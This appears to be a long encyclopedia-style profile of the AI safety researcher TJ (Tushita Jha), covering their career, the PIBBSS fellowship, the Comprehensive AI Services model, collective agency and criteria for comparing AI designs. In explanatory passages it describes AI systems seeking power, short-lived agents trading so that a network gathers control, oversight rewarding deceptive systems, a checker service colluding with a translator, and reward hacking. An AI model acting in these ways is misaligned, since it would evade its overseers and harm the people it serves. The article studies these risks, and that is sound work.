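# TJ (Tushita Jha) on agency, complex systems and AI safety

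## TJ's career, writings and view of conceptual research

TJ (Tushita Jha, listed as Tushant Jha in some earlier records) is a researcher in AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. In their public work, which is conceptual, TJ examines the ideas that safety researchers use, such as "agent" and "alignment" (roughly, making AI systems do what is good for people), and whether those ideas fit the systems that developers are likely to build. TJ has argued that advanced AI may look more like an economy than a single mind, that common criteria can be used to compare different ways of building AI, and that the word "alignment" covers several distinct problems. The body of work is small and mostly collaborative.

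In their profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by careful reasoning, TJ describes themself as a former research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a co-founder of PIBBSS and a former research director of the AI Objectives Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI, a multidisciplinary group at Oxford University, in 2005 to study what *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) calls big-picture questions for human civilisation. It closed in 2024. TJ has a background in software engineering and has researched the ethical and evolutionary aspects of AI progress, according to a biography from their time at FHI on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technology.

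PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is a programme that brings scholars of natural and social systems into AI safety. Nora Ammann, who co-founded it with TJ, directed it from 2021 until she left for a British government research programme in July 2024. TJ is not among the five members of the board that Ammann announced in *New Executive Team and Board* (2024). The AI Objectives Institute, founded by the internet security pioneer Peter Eckersley, is a nonprofit research lab that works on the intersection of AI and institutions. One of its projects, Talk to the City, uses a language model to sort many free-text survey answers into distinct viewpoints that a reader can then question.

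As of November 2026, TJ lists only one current position, as a research affiliate at the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a project at the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden. Karim Jebari, the philosopher who ran the centre, writes that he "recently led" it, so TJ's affiliation may be ending, although work under the centre's name continues. TJ appears to have published nothing new in 2025 or 2026. Their latest post on the Alignment Forum, where they write as "particlemania", is from May 2024.

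That post, *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* (2024), needs careful attribution. Peli Grietzer wrote it, drawing on TJ's internal writings at the AI Objectives Institute, and a footnote credits both of them with drafting its contents. TJ's *Danger of motivatiogenesis in interdisciplinary work* (2021), at the other end of the list, is mostly a quotation from somebody else.

| Date | Work | Who wrote it |
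|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2021 | *Danger of motivatiogenesis in interdisciplinary work* | TJ alone, as a short introduction to a passage by Artem Kaznatcheev |
| 19 August 2022 | *Epistemic Artefacts of (conceptual) AI alignment research* | Nora Ammann, who credits many of the ideas to TJ |
| Late 2022 | *The economy as an analogy for advanced AI systems* | Jointly, Rose Hadshar and TJ |
| 11 December 2022 | *Reflections on the PIBBSS Fellowship 2022* | Jointly, Ammann and TJ |
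| 2023 | *Announcing "Key Phenomena in AI Risk"*, on a reading group | Jointly, Ammann and TJ |
| 2023 | *Paradigms and Theory Choice in AI* | TJ alone |
| 5 February 2024, on the forums in May | *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* | Grietzer, from TJ's internal writings |

*Paradigms and Theory Choice in AI* is thus the only extended argument in TJ's own words. Readers can be confident that TJ contributed to the thinking in TJ's other works, but they can much less often be sure that TJ wrote a particular sentence.

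### Four terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about goals, such as a chess program that picks its moves in order to win. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, so that one can describe an agent as seeking the highest expected number. Suppose the chess program counts a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A bold move that wins 60% of the time and otherwise loses has an expected value of 0.6. A cautious move that wins 30% of the time and otherwise draws has an expected value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so the program plays the cautious move.

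Optimisation is broader because it doesn't require anything to make choices. It is any process that pushes a system towards states that score well on some measure. For example, when a patient takes antibiotics, resistant bacteria leave more descendants, so the population becomes more resistant even though no bacterium aims at this.

Much of TJ's work concerns cases where it is unclear whether a complex system is an agent. A complex system has many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour is hard to predict from the individual parts. In an ant colony, for example, ants lay scent on the way back from food. Those on the shorter of two paths return sooner, so scent builds up faster there and more ants follow it. The colony settles on the shorter path without any ant having compared the two. Each ant follows a local rule, yet the colony as a whole seems to pursue something.

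### What conceptual research produces

Ammann's *Epistemic Artefacts*, written in August 2022, identifies four products of conceptual research. It is part of *Thoughts in Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment*, her series on how the field comes to know things. What a researcher produces in a year of thinking about the concept of agency is less obvious than what comes from building a model or running an experiment.

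Clarified concepts come first in Ammann's list. She compares them to maps, because researchers cannot state the problem properly without a good account of intelligence, agency or preference. Risk scenarios, which she compares to monsters on the map, describe how advanced AI could damage civilisation and by what mechanism. To show why they are useful, she suggests that one could in principle make the future safe by finding and blocking every such scenario, though she does not recommend this as a plan. Descriptions of target behaviour set out how people should want an AI to behave. Some of these depend on what humans value, but others may not. Her example is truthfulness, which one might specify without first settling human values. Full proposals combine the other three into a plan for building advanced AI safely.

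Ammann uses agency to show in general terms how the products depend on each other, and a comment by TJ on the Alignment Forum allows a more exact version. If an agent is conceived as one bounded system with one goal, the matching risk scenario is an AI that gathers power, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more power. A natural target behaviour is then short-sightedness, since an AI whose goal expires tonight gains little from power it would hold next year. The resulting proposal is to build only AIs whose goals have deadlines.

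TJ pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Many time-bound agents could trade with each other in such a way that the network as a whole seeks power over the long term. An AI that stops tonight might give resources to one that runs until tomorrow in return for help now, and the second might make the same deal with a third, though none of them looks past its own deadline. If a network can count as an agent, the risk scenario no longer requires any single AI to plan for the long term. Making every AI short-sighted is therefore not enough, because the harm comes from the trades between them. The proposal would need rules about trade among AIs as well as deadlines.

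The proposal also gives its author reason to revisit the new concept of agency, because anyone drafting those rules would have to decide which AIs belong to the network, and the concept gives little help with that. TJ touched on this difficulty in another comment, about a 2023 paper by the philosopher Samir Okasha on agency in biology. TJ wrote that an organism has enough structural integrity for its boundary to be well defined, whereas applying agency to collectives may bring benefits and drawbacks that do not arise for organisms.

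TJ wrote only that such trade *may* produce the outcome, and gave no model of when the bargains would hold together. The example therefore shows that deadlines alone do not guarantee safety, but not that the danger is likely. A weakness of Ammann's scheme is that it has no test for when a concept is clear enough to build on. She could cite many examples of clarified concepts and risk scenarios but, as she remarked, not many target behaviours or full proposals. A sceptic could take that imbalance as evidence that conceptual researchers stick to the work they find comfortable. Her reply is that all four products are real contributions, provided that researchers keep returning to the hard part of the problem.

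### Why PIBBSS looked to biology and social science

If AI safety needs better concepts, it makes sense to look in fields that have already worked on them. In 2022 nobody could study a superhuman AI directly, but whole disciplines had spent a century or more studying how brains, ecosystems, markets and legal orders process information, adapt and pursue ends. PIBBSS therefore invited applications not only from neuroscientists but also from ecologists, linguists, legal theorists and media scholars. Its organisers, who call the approach a bet, expected outside disciplines to supply evidence and vocabulary and to notice problems that people trained in machine learning overlook.

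Comparisons of AI with animals or markets are open to the objection that AI systems differ from both. Evolution shaped animals under pressures that no data centre reproduces, and the vividness of an analogy can make it misleading. Ammann and TJ accepted this point in PIBBSS's account of the 2022 fellowship, where they wrote of staying vigilant about disanalogies and said they were sceptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it".

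TJ had drawn attention to a related hazard the year before, in a 2021 linkpost about an idea from the computational biologist Kaznatcheev. Kaznatcheev coined the word "motivatiogenesis" for the way a research topic can acquire a justification that nobody ever gave. A weak researcher tells biologists that a model is interesting because computer scientists study it, and tells computer scientists that it is interesting because it is biologically realistic. Neither audience knows the other field well enough to object, so a poor paper gets through. After a few such papers, the next author can write that the model is standard in the field, and the subfield begins to work on questions that no longer bear on anything real. Kaznatcheev's remedy is to require that work between two fields contribute to each of them, judged by that field's own standards. TJ added only a few lines, recommending the concept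 to people who do interdisciplinary exploration. It is still fair to hold PIBBSS to this standard, since a project that impresses alignment researchers as biology and biologists as alignment research would fail in the way Kaznatcheev describes.

### The 2022 fellowship

The first fellowship ran for twelve weeks from mid-June 2022. Of 121 applicants, about 60 received a work task, about 40 had an interview, and 20 became fellows. They worked with fourteen mentors, most of them alignment researchers. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from the brain sciences, four from physics or complex systems, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. Six had almost no previous exposure to AI risk, and only four had technical exposure to it. The fellows prepared in a six-week reading group and each received $3,000 a month.

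The organisers estimated that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on a promising line of research, and that 11 to 15 gained significant exposure to AI risk. They believed the programme had made a real difference to 12. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight rated the fellowship as at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, including six who rated it strictly better. These figures are encouraging but weak evidence, because PIBBSS was judging its own programme about three months after it ended, without a comparison group, and the survey lacks answers from four mentors.

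Nine of the 18 projects dealt with the foundations of agency, complex systems or the nature of minds, and roughly half of those gained momentum. Ammann and TJ attributed this to shared vocabulary, because decision theorists and alignment researchers already ask similar questions in similar words. They also conceded that the benefit to safety is mostly indirect. The five projects that tried to carry ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology into prosaic alignment, which means making systems built with present-day machine learning safe, had the most trouble. The fellows had to invent a vocabulary as they went, and those who succeeded tended to know machine learning already. With so few projects, the contrast is suggestive at best, but it fits Kaznatcheev's warning, since the transfer worked where somebody could meet the standards of both fields.

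The main failure was that too little of the progress was published in a form outsiders could read. This was partly because fellows with academic careers in mind held out for journal papers when a forum post would have been quicker. One reader asked why the retrospective linked to none of the research it praised. The organisers answered that some teams had manuscripts under submission, others were still working or checking whether publication might be hazardous, and some projects existed mainly to inform a mentor. These explanations are reasonable, but they also mean that outsiders could not check the estimate of 6 to 10 successes at the time.

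The programme easily attracted philosophers and physicists but recruited too few people from legal and political theory or institutional economics. Researchers in those fields know the most about how institutions steer behaviour, and their expertise matters for TJ's later arguments.

Results from later cohorts give the diagnosis some support. After the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS reported more complete research from a more senior group, including an interpretability paper (on the inner workings of AI models) that a mentor rated at the 70th percentile for its field. The programme has continued without TJ in any announced role, and in 2026 PIBBSS recruited for its first winter fellowship, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027.

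## AI services compared with an economy, and how a group can act like an agent

Institutional economists study why some work happens inside one firm and some between firms. Similarly, TJ and the researcher Rose Hadshar have asked whether the most capable AI will be one general system or many specialised systems that trade and cooperate. They approached this question through Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), the model Eric Drexler set out in the 2019 FHI report *Reframing Superintelligence*.

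### Drexler's services model

Writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, had usually pictured a single rational agent with a utility function. Drexler thinks this picture comes from an idealised model of human decision-makers and fits actual AI poorly. He starts from the observation that developers build systems to perform tasks for somebody. In CAIS, advanced AI is a collection of specialised services. The collection is generally intelligent because one of its services develops new ones, so it can meet needs that no existing service covers. Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe. A good translator needs to know a lot about the world, but its task ends once it has produced the translation.

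CAIS allows for agents as one kind of product. But Drexler denies that a system of services must itself have a utility function, even if each service has one. For example, suppose three services decide by majority whether to build a dam, a port or a railway. The first ranks them dam, port, railway; the second port, railway, dam; and the third railway, dam, port. A majority then prefers the dam to the port, the port to the railway, and the railway to the dam. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the dam a higher number than itself.

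Drexler also distinguishes utility from reward. Reward is the score that a training program uses to adjust a model. When a chess program plays well in training, its score makes similar moves more likely in future. A utility function would describe what the finished program seeks, which need not be a high score. So training by reward may or may not produce an agent that seeks reward, and only experiments can settle what a particular system pursues.

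Drexler uses the model both to describe how AI development works and to recommend keeping it that way. He does not present it as safe in itself. Services could help people build dangerous agents, empower criminals or make products addictive, and he writes that the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors" need further study.

### Why one system might not do everything

TJ did the original thinking for the series *Some comments on the CAIS paradigm* in 2020 and 2021, and Rose Hadshar joined for the writing in 2022. In their November 2022 post, they use the economy to explain why CAIS might be plausible, though they don't claim that Drexler reached the idea this way. People want both an economy and advanced AI to serve human needs, and the two will probably become hard to tell apart as AI spreads through business, so it seems reasonable to use what economists know about economies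 to think about advanced AI.

No single company makes everything. Specialisation is efficient, and a family business that tried to build its own smartphones from scratch would waste a lot of money. But economies of scope, the savings from producing several things together, favour firms that make many things. A petrol station, for example, can sell snacks at little extra cost because it already has the building and the staff. If such savings extended across the whole economy, one monopoly would supply everything. Hadshar and TJ suggest that this does not happen partly because coordination costs grow with the size of an organisation. Beyond some point, prices carry information between separate firms more cheaply than managers can pass it to the centre of one large firm.

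An invented example shows how the forces combine. A company can do its own accounts for 100 a month. A specialist charges 70, and dealing with the specialist costs another 20, so the company outsources and saves 10. If its existing staff could do the accounts for an extra 80, it would keep the work in-house. Drexler expects AI services to face the same kind of choice, and expects that calling on another service will usually take fewer resources than learning every task.

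Hadshar and TJ use this reasoning to answer a common argument that tools tend to become agents because a system that acts gets more done than one that only advises. They reply that additional agency takes resources, and that delegating to another system may take fewer. They concede that above some level of capability, a single system might suddenly gain new economies of scope. They deferred that question to a second part, which seems never to have appeared. The series page listed only the first post in October 2025, and TJ's forum profile showed no sequel in June 2026. This is a serious gap because the case for many services over one general system depends on the answer.

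The economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that the obstacles to a firm growing without limit seem intrinsic to human firms but not to AI. People can pass on only so much of what they know, and many would rather not work, so firms pay for meetings and supervision. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to design them not to shirk. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling organisational costs cause a sudden change from many specialised firms to a few large ones operating across many industries.

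This weakens the analogy but does not overturn it, because the same chapter predicts that AI will also make buying and selling easier. In the accounts example, AI might reduce the 20 the company spends dealing with a specialist, or it might reduce the cost of doing the work in-house, and the boundary of the firm depends on which falls further. Even if one company had a monopoly, it could own thousands of specialised services rather than one giant mind, so the AI would still look like CAIS.

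### What changes if AI resembles an economy

In the older picture of an intelligence explosion, one AI becomes able to redesign itself, and each redesign makes it better at the next. Hadshar and TJ recast this as reinvestment in research. Some services do AI research, their results improve the next generation of research services, and progress accelerates without any system modifying itself. If the first round of improvements takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the rounds take 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, and the total never exceeds 24. An explosion could therefore be just as fast under CAIS, but the research would pass through many separate steps, which Drexler argues people could guide and monitor from outside the central research loop.

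The usual model treats a person as a principal, someone who instructs an agent to act on their behalf. In the economic picture, people are consumers, and AI services are producers that also buy from one another. Hadshar and TJ were unsure whether the distinction matters in theory, since one relationship might reduce to the other, but they thought it could help with cases where many people deal with many AIs.

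A principal has authority over an agent, whereas a consumer influences a producer mainly by being able to pay. This difference matters if people run out of things to trade. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If buyers cannot reliably tell ordinary machines from "mutant" ones that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. In a different model, from *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026), the most powerful agents bring no economic benefit to people or weaker AIs in any equilibrium. Both results are theoretical and depend on their models' assumptions, but they show that a working market does not guarantee that AI serves its human customers.

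Oversight in CAIS resembles regulation. Governments regulate companies partly because of externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction, such as smoke from a factory. In CAIS, a network of services would test, monitor and audit other services for similar reasons. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) develops a similar idea and proposes markets whose rules people design in advance so that trade among agents serves social goals. Hadshar and TJ also compare manipulative marketing with reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, an addictive service can sell well without serving its customers well.

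The analogy also suggests that advanced AI will be modular, with distinct parts that exchange work. This could make the AI easier to understand, because an inspector could read the messages between parts even if each part remained opaque. Hadshar and TJ add that this holds only if people can read the modules and their connections. If services communicate in a form people can't understand, a large group of them may be no easier to inspect than one large system.

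### From single agents to groups

Dividing AI into services does not remove the danger of agency if the services together pursue a goal that no one chose. This would be a case of collective agency, in which a group acts towards a goal even though its individual parts may not. TJ included the topic in "Key Phenomena in AI Risk", a reading curriculum they developed with input from Ammann, Sahil Kulshrestha and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. PIBBSS ran it as a reading group in the summer of 2023 and again that winter. It was aimed at people from fields such as philosophy and biology and was largely neutral about solutions.

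After an introductory meeting, week 1 covers why a machine might be able to do what TJ calls "consequentialist cognition", which means choosing actions for their results. Week 2 covers why such intelligence is hard to direct towards good ends. Week 3 covers instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same means, such as money or staying switched on. Week 4 covers systems that try to predict everything. Even a system that aimed for perfect forecasts could have reason to gather ever more data and computing power. Week 5 covers how oversight may give deceptive systems an advantage if inspectors remove only the misbehaviour they can see and leave the rest in place.

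Most of these themes make sense for a single system with a reasonably clear goal. The claim in Week 6 is that even an incoherent collection of optimising systems, with no such goal, could push the world in a harmful direction. For example, the collective preferences of the three services that voted on a dam, a port and a railway run in a circle, so the group has no utility function. But if all three projects need land, the group will keep acquiring it whichever project is ahead, and a farmer in the way would face steady pressure despite the group's inconsistent preferences.

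Drexler's model allows for something close to this. He writes that the goals usually associated with instrumental convergence can arise as "tropisms", by analogy with a plant's growth towards light, but he insists that a system with tropisms differs from an agent with a will. TJ's week 6 and Drexler's report are therefore compatible. A collection of services may fail every formal test for being an agent and still need watching, because tropisms can do harm even without a will.

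### Short-lived agents that trade

TJ's most specific suggestion about collective agency is in the comment on time-bound agents described earlier, where TJ was replying to a forum post that proposed a shutdown timer. Under the proposal, an agent gets a normal reward until a deadline and a large penalty if it is still running afterwards. If the agent can earn between 0 and 10 from its task and the penalty is 1,000, a policy that overruns with probability *q* has an expected reward of at most 10 − 1,000*q*. A policy that is certain to shut down on time gets at least 0, so if one is available, the best policy overruns with a probability of at most 1%.

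Such an agent can still seek power before its deadline. The alignment researcher John Wentworth also objected that a laundry robot with ten minutes to work might make a deal with someone who plans further ahead. The robot could build a lasting AI that gathers resources, and promise those resources to anyone who helps with the laundry now. TJ added that the long-term planner may be unnecessary, because trades among short-lived agents might be enough.

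In a toy example that is not TJ's own model, each agent is active for one period. The first buys a computing cluster at 100, spends 4 improving it, sells it at 110 and keeps 6. The next buys it at 110, spends 4 and sells it at 120. After ten such sales, the price is 200. The agents have spent 40 on improvements and kept 60 in profit, and the cluster has grown steadily even though no agent planned beyond its own period.

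Now suppose everyone knows that the final holder will have no use for the cluster and nobody to sell it to. That holder will not pay 200. The tenth agent can foresee this and will not pay 190, so the ninth has no buyer and will not pay 180. The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, so the first never buys the cluster.

The chain can survive if the final holder has an immediate use for the cluster worth at least 200, such as one very large computing job, or if nobody knows which sale will be the last. If an unsold cluster is worthless, the first agent puts in 104 to receive 110, so it buys only if it thinks the chance of finding a buyer is above about 95%. The tenth puts in 194 to receive 200 and needs a chance above 97%. Because buyers need more confidence as the price rises, a chain that depends only on resale becomes increasingly fragile.

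An asset can also have a high price without giving its holder power. The danger TJ has in mind would arise only if the agents passed on something that gives its holder control over events, and used some of their spending to protect it from people who might take it away. A safety rule could target this directly, for example by returning an agent's assets to a human owner at the agent's deadline, so that it has nothing to sell to a successor.

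### Where a group begins and ends

A rule of that kind faces the boundary problem that TJ raised in their comment on Okasha. Okasha, writing about the "Return of the Organism" movement in the philosophy of biology, treats agency as one candidate for explaining an organism's autonomy, along with ideas such as self-maintenance and individuality. TJ found that reasonable for organisms. But a chain of traders has no physical boundary like an organism's skin, and it is hard to say whether the firm that supplies electricity to the cluster belongs to the group or to its surroundings.

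Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, avoids the problem by not calling such groups agents. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever participants carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front.

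Critch's more worrying example is the "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, faster than regulators can follow, and sell people cheap goods that make it hard to prove harm in court. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch also describes a version in which engineers are automated before managers, and another in which banks automate themselves to keep up. These end the same way, because competitive pressure works as a control loop that keeps pushing towards faster production. He concludes that making each AI system care about people is valuable but probably insufficient, and that society also needs to reduce the competitive pressure.

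Hadshar and TJ noticed that the production web and CAIS describe similar worlds. Critch's story ends in extinction because he was looking for threats, while Drexler was looking for designs and described useful services. The comparison is a good reason not to treat CAIS as a safety plan on its own. But the production web is a story, and one commenter found a weak point in it. A company whose AI really served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade just as efficiently, so it is unclear when it would spend its resources against their interests. The story depends on owners losing track of what their companies are doing. Critch makes this plausible by describing board members who can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them, but he does not show that it must happen.

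Critch gives an informal test for readers who want to call such a process an agent. Its boundary should cut across the boundaries of its members, and it should tend to keep working when somebody interferes with one of them. In the toy case, one could remove a trader and see whether the cluster still changes hands and grows. The chain passes the second part of the test if another buyer steps in. If the price collapses instead, the chain was only a series of separate bargains.

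### Evidence from groups of AI agents

Pricing software is some of the best evidence that AI systems can produce a group result that no one programmed. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which independent algorithms, repeatedly setting prices against each other, learned to keep them above the competitive level. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that each algorithm gets poor results when it cuts its price and stops exploring before it finds something better. These findings support TJ's general point that simple systems can have an unwanted effect together. They are weaker support for collective agency, because every seller gains from high prices, so there is no need to credit the group with a goal of its own.

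*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) places such cases in a wider scheme. Agents may fail to coordinate although they share a goal, come into conflict because their goals differ, or collude where people want them to compete. The paper lists "emergent agency" as one of seven factors that can lead to these failures. The term covers both capabilities and goals that appear only when systems combine. The paper calls for experiments and theories on how such goals arise, which suggests that researchers knew little about them in early 2025. It also describes groups of advanced agents as still rare, but this is out of date because agents have since spread commercially.

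TJ's trading conjecture could now be tested experimentally. Hadfield and Koh point out that economists can test AI agents in the laboratory more cheaply than human subjects and in far larger numbers. A researcher could give agents strict deadlines and assets that outlast them, vary whether the final holder has any use for those assets, and measure whether control becomes concentrated over many generations. If control became concentrated only when some agents had long-term goals, Wentworth's original objection would be enough to explain the danger. If this also happened when every agent stopped at its deadline, TJ would be right that the danger doesn't require a planner.

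## Three criteria for comparing ways to build AI

*Paradigms and Theory Choice in AI* (August 2023), TJ's most formal public piece, is about how to judge whether services or agents are the better way to build advanced AI. It grew out of their work on CAIS at FHI and starts from a problem in the philosophy of science.

### From scientific theories to designs

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the theories, tools and assumptions that guide work in a scientific field. Sometimes a new paradigm replaces an old one, as when doctors began to blame disease on germs instead of bad air. Supporters of rival paradigms may disagree about methods and even about what needs explaining, so they can lack a common standard for choosing between the paradigms. Kuhn called this the problem of theory choice. He listed values that scientists share, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, but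 thought reasonable scientists could weigh them differently.

TJ carries the problem over to engineering, where choosing a design paradigm also means choosing what will exist. By contrast, when physicists moved from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's, they changed their description of the planets but not the planets themselves. TJ defines a design paradigm as a space of blueprints together with a way of reasoning about the artefacts people build from them. Car engineering, for instance, covers how to build a car, predict its behaviour and repair it. In AI, TJ counts the move from programs that learned by playing against themselves in simulations to language models as a change of paradigm. The definition also helps explain why Drexler's model is both a description and a recommendation, since developers will build services if enough of them think in terms of services.

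Design paradigms are easier to compare than scientific ones, because an engineer who adopts one accepts only part of a worldview. Car and railway engineers rely on the same physics and work side by side. Design paradigms can also merge. TJ's example is early hovercraft, which combined aerodynamics with torpedo-boat design.

### Adaptivity, economy and controllability

Let K be a design paradigm and A an artefact that engineers build with it. A functioning is a claim about how an artefact works or what purpose it fulfils. The set 𝓕 contains all such claims, and F ⊂ 𝓕 contains those the engineers want to be true of A. For a car, F might include "it carries four people" and "it starts on a cold morning".

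K does well on adaptivity if it justifies believing that A will achieve F across a class of operating conditions E. For a car, these conditions include rain and poor roads but not the bottom of a lake. Operating conditions can also include the artefact's history, such as a car having already travelled 10,000 km.

Economy requires K to justify the belief that A will achieve F within a resource budget R proportionate to F's economic uses. A paradigm can compete by achieving a larger F (in AI, competence at more tasks) or the same F with less data, computing power or money.

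Controllability concerns the user's ability to direct the artefact. Let Θ be the set of control settings, and let f: Θ → 2^𝓕 assign to each setting a set of functionings (2^𝓕 is the collection of all subsets of 𝓕). K must justify the belief that A will achieve f(θ) whenever the setting is θ. For example, if θ is a fully pressed brake pedal, f(θ) includes stopping within a certain distance.

All three criteria concern what K justifies believing as well as how A behaves. A villager who copies an old bridge may build one as strong as an engineer's, but only the engineer can work out in advance how much load it will carry.

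Powerful AI makes adaptivity harder to achieve because the system could reshape the conditions it works in, unlike a car, which does not change the weather. It could also change itself. TJ therefore adds adaptive consistency, the requirement that a system not modify itself into something that K can no longer describe. The system may still learn, as long as its designers' reasoning covers the result.

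The criteria can conflict when buyers pay only for narrow performance. TJ treats the alignment tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of making an AI system aligned, as a rough measure of the trade-off between controllability and economy. If an aligned system costs 12 cents a page and an equally capable unaligned one costs 10, the tax is 20%. TJ compares the trade-off between adaptivity and economy to a well-known one in machine learning, where training a model to withstand unusual inputs can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. The criteria don't always conflict, since buyers will also pay for control when a product is of little use without it, as with a car's steering.

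TJ does not say how to weigh the criteria against each other, or when a budget is "proportionate". Kuhn's difficulty therefore applies here too, because two engineers could agree on every score and still choose differently.

### An example with contracts

Suppose a firm wants an AI system to translate German contracts into English. F requires fewer than one serious error (one that changes somebody's rights) per 1,000 pages. E covers typed and scanned contracts, and includes the system's condition after translating 100,000 pages. R is 50 cents a page. Θ has two settings: "literal", which preserves every clause for use in court, and "plain", which rewrites the contract for a busy manager.

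One design links separate services. The first reads the page and introduces 2 serious errors per 1,000 pages, the second translates it and introduces 6 more, and a checker catches 90% of these errors. That leaves 0.8 per 1,000 pages, which is within the limit. Reading costs 10 cents, translating 20 and checking 15, so a literal translation costs 45 cents. A plain translation also needs a rewriting service, which adds 10 cents and puts the total over budget.

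The other design is a single agent that does the whole job in either setting for 30 cents. In a trial of 10,000 pages it makes 6 serious errors, or 0.6 per 1,000. This looks better, but an agent with a true rate of exactly one per 1,000 would still make six or fewer errors in a trial of that size about 13% of the time. At the same observed rate, a trial of 30,000 pages would show 18 errors, and an agent with a true rate of one per 1,000 would make that few only about 1% of the time. The longer trial would therefore give the firm much better grounds for believing that the agent meets the limit.

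The services also depend on how many errors the checker catches, which the firm could overestimate. If the checker learned from the same texts as the translator and shares its blind spots, it might catch only 80% of the errors, which would leave 1.6 per 1,000. But the firm can test the checker separately by planting errors for it to find.

If the agent rewrites its own working instructions after every job, then by page 100,000 the original trial is little evidence of how it will behave. The agent therefore fails on adaptive consistency unless the firm freezes the instructions or keeps repeating the trial. The firm also has less control over the agent. With the services, the firm gets a literal translation by leaving out the rewriting service. It can only instruct the agent to translate literally, and in 2 of 100 test contracts the agent still clears up an ambiguity that the parties left in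 on purpose. A firm that translates for courts should probably choose the services, while one that wants cheap summaries has good reason to choose the agent and keep testing it.

### Four criticisms of AI services

In 2019 and 2020 TJ discussed CAIS with several alignment researchers, sorted their criticisms into four kinds, and matched each kind to a criterion. The short names and translation examples in this table are additions.

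| Criticism | Criterion | How it could arise in the translation example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence: services will turn into agents anyway, through collusion or because one power-seeking service comes to dominate | Adaptivity, through adaptive consistency | The checker learns to pass the translator's mistakes because both score well when jobs finish quickly |
| Relocation: the hard part of alignment only moves into the services that handle security or research | Controllability | The checker has to be so capable that somebody must first align the checker |
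| Capability: agents can solve valuable problems that no reachable collection of services can | Economy, through a larger F | Only an agent can settle an unclear clause by negotiating with both parties |
| Efficiency: with enough data, computing power and model size, an integrated agent outperforms services | Economy, through a smaller R | The agent does the same work for 30 cents instead of 45 |

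The word "reachable" matters in the capability criticism because Drexler defines comprehensive services so broadly that they include anything an agent could do for people, even coordinating other services and building new ones. A critic therefore has to argue that developers could not build comprehensive services in practice.

TJ claims that the emergence and relocation criticisms are logically independent. In one case, the services turn into an agent, but controlling them was easier than aligning an agent from scratch, and the agent that emerges is aligned. In another, the security services have to be aligned agents, but the whole collection never becomes a single agent that maximises a utility function. Both criticisms could also be right, or both could be wrong.

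Whether the emergence of an aligned agent counts against the relocation criticism depends on how one reads the criticism. Taken literally, it says that making CAIS safe requires aligning agents. If the services have become a safe agent, somebody has aligned an agent, so the criticism looks correct. TJ's version is about whether people can solve the control problem with the tools of the services paradigm or must bring in another paradigm. On that reading, the case counts against the criticism, because the services paradigm was enough.

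The criticisms can be logically independent and still be correlated, and TJ does not claim otherwise. Both become more likely if useful work needs a powerful coordinator with long-range plans. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it does, and that each criticism has an 80% chance of being right if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Each is then 50% likely overall. The chance that both are right is 34%, compared with 25% if they were independent, and learning that one is right raises the probability of the other from 50% to 68%. The connection could also run the other way, since strong, well-aligned security agents might stop other agents from emerging. Either way, someone who changes their mind about one criticism should usually reconsider the other.

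### Richard Ngo's objections

TJ's essay refers readers to Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which makes some of the same criticisms in more detail. Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, agreed that services would probably replace people in most difficult jobs well before any single system could do everything, but doubted that the model would hold after that.

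Ngo's central objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. In TJ's terms, a designer can avoid the economic criticisms by making each service more capable, but then faces the criticisms about control and emergence. The four criticisms are therefore connected in practice, even if they are logically separate.

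Ngo raised the capability criticism when he questioned whether tasks could be divided among services. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. He allowed that advanced AI might have parts, but argued that developers who insist on parts with roles people can understand will lose to those who let training determine the structure. Without that requirement, he added, each lobe of the human brain could be called a service. Ngo also made a version of the efficiency criticism. People reuse the same mental faculties for most tasks, so if many services need similar faculties, it may be more efficient to build them once in a single system.

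On emergence, Ngo described a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI system's advice. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and the services merge into one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. One commenter replied that a person could stay in charge and check the AI's plans without slowing the company much. Ngo answered that such a person would be more like today's board of directors, with the AI as chief executive. They disagree about how much a person can still understand and refuse when an AI system does nearly all the thinking.

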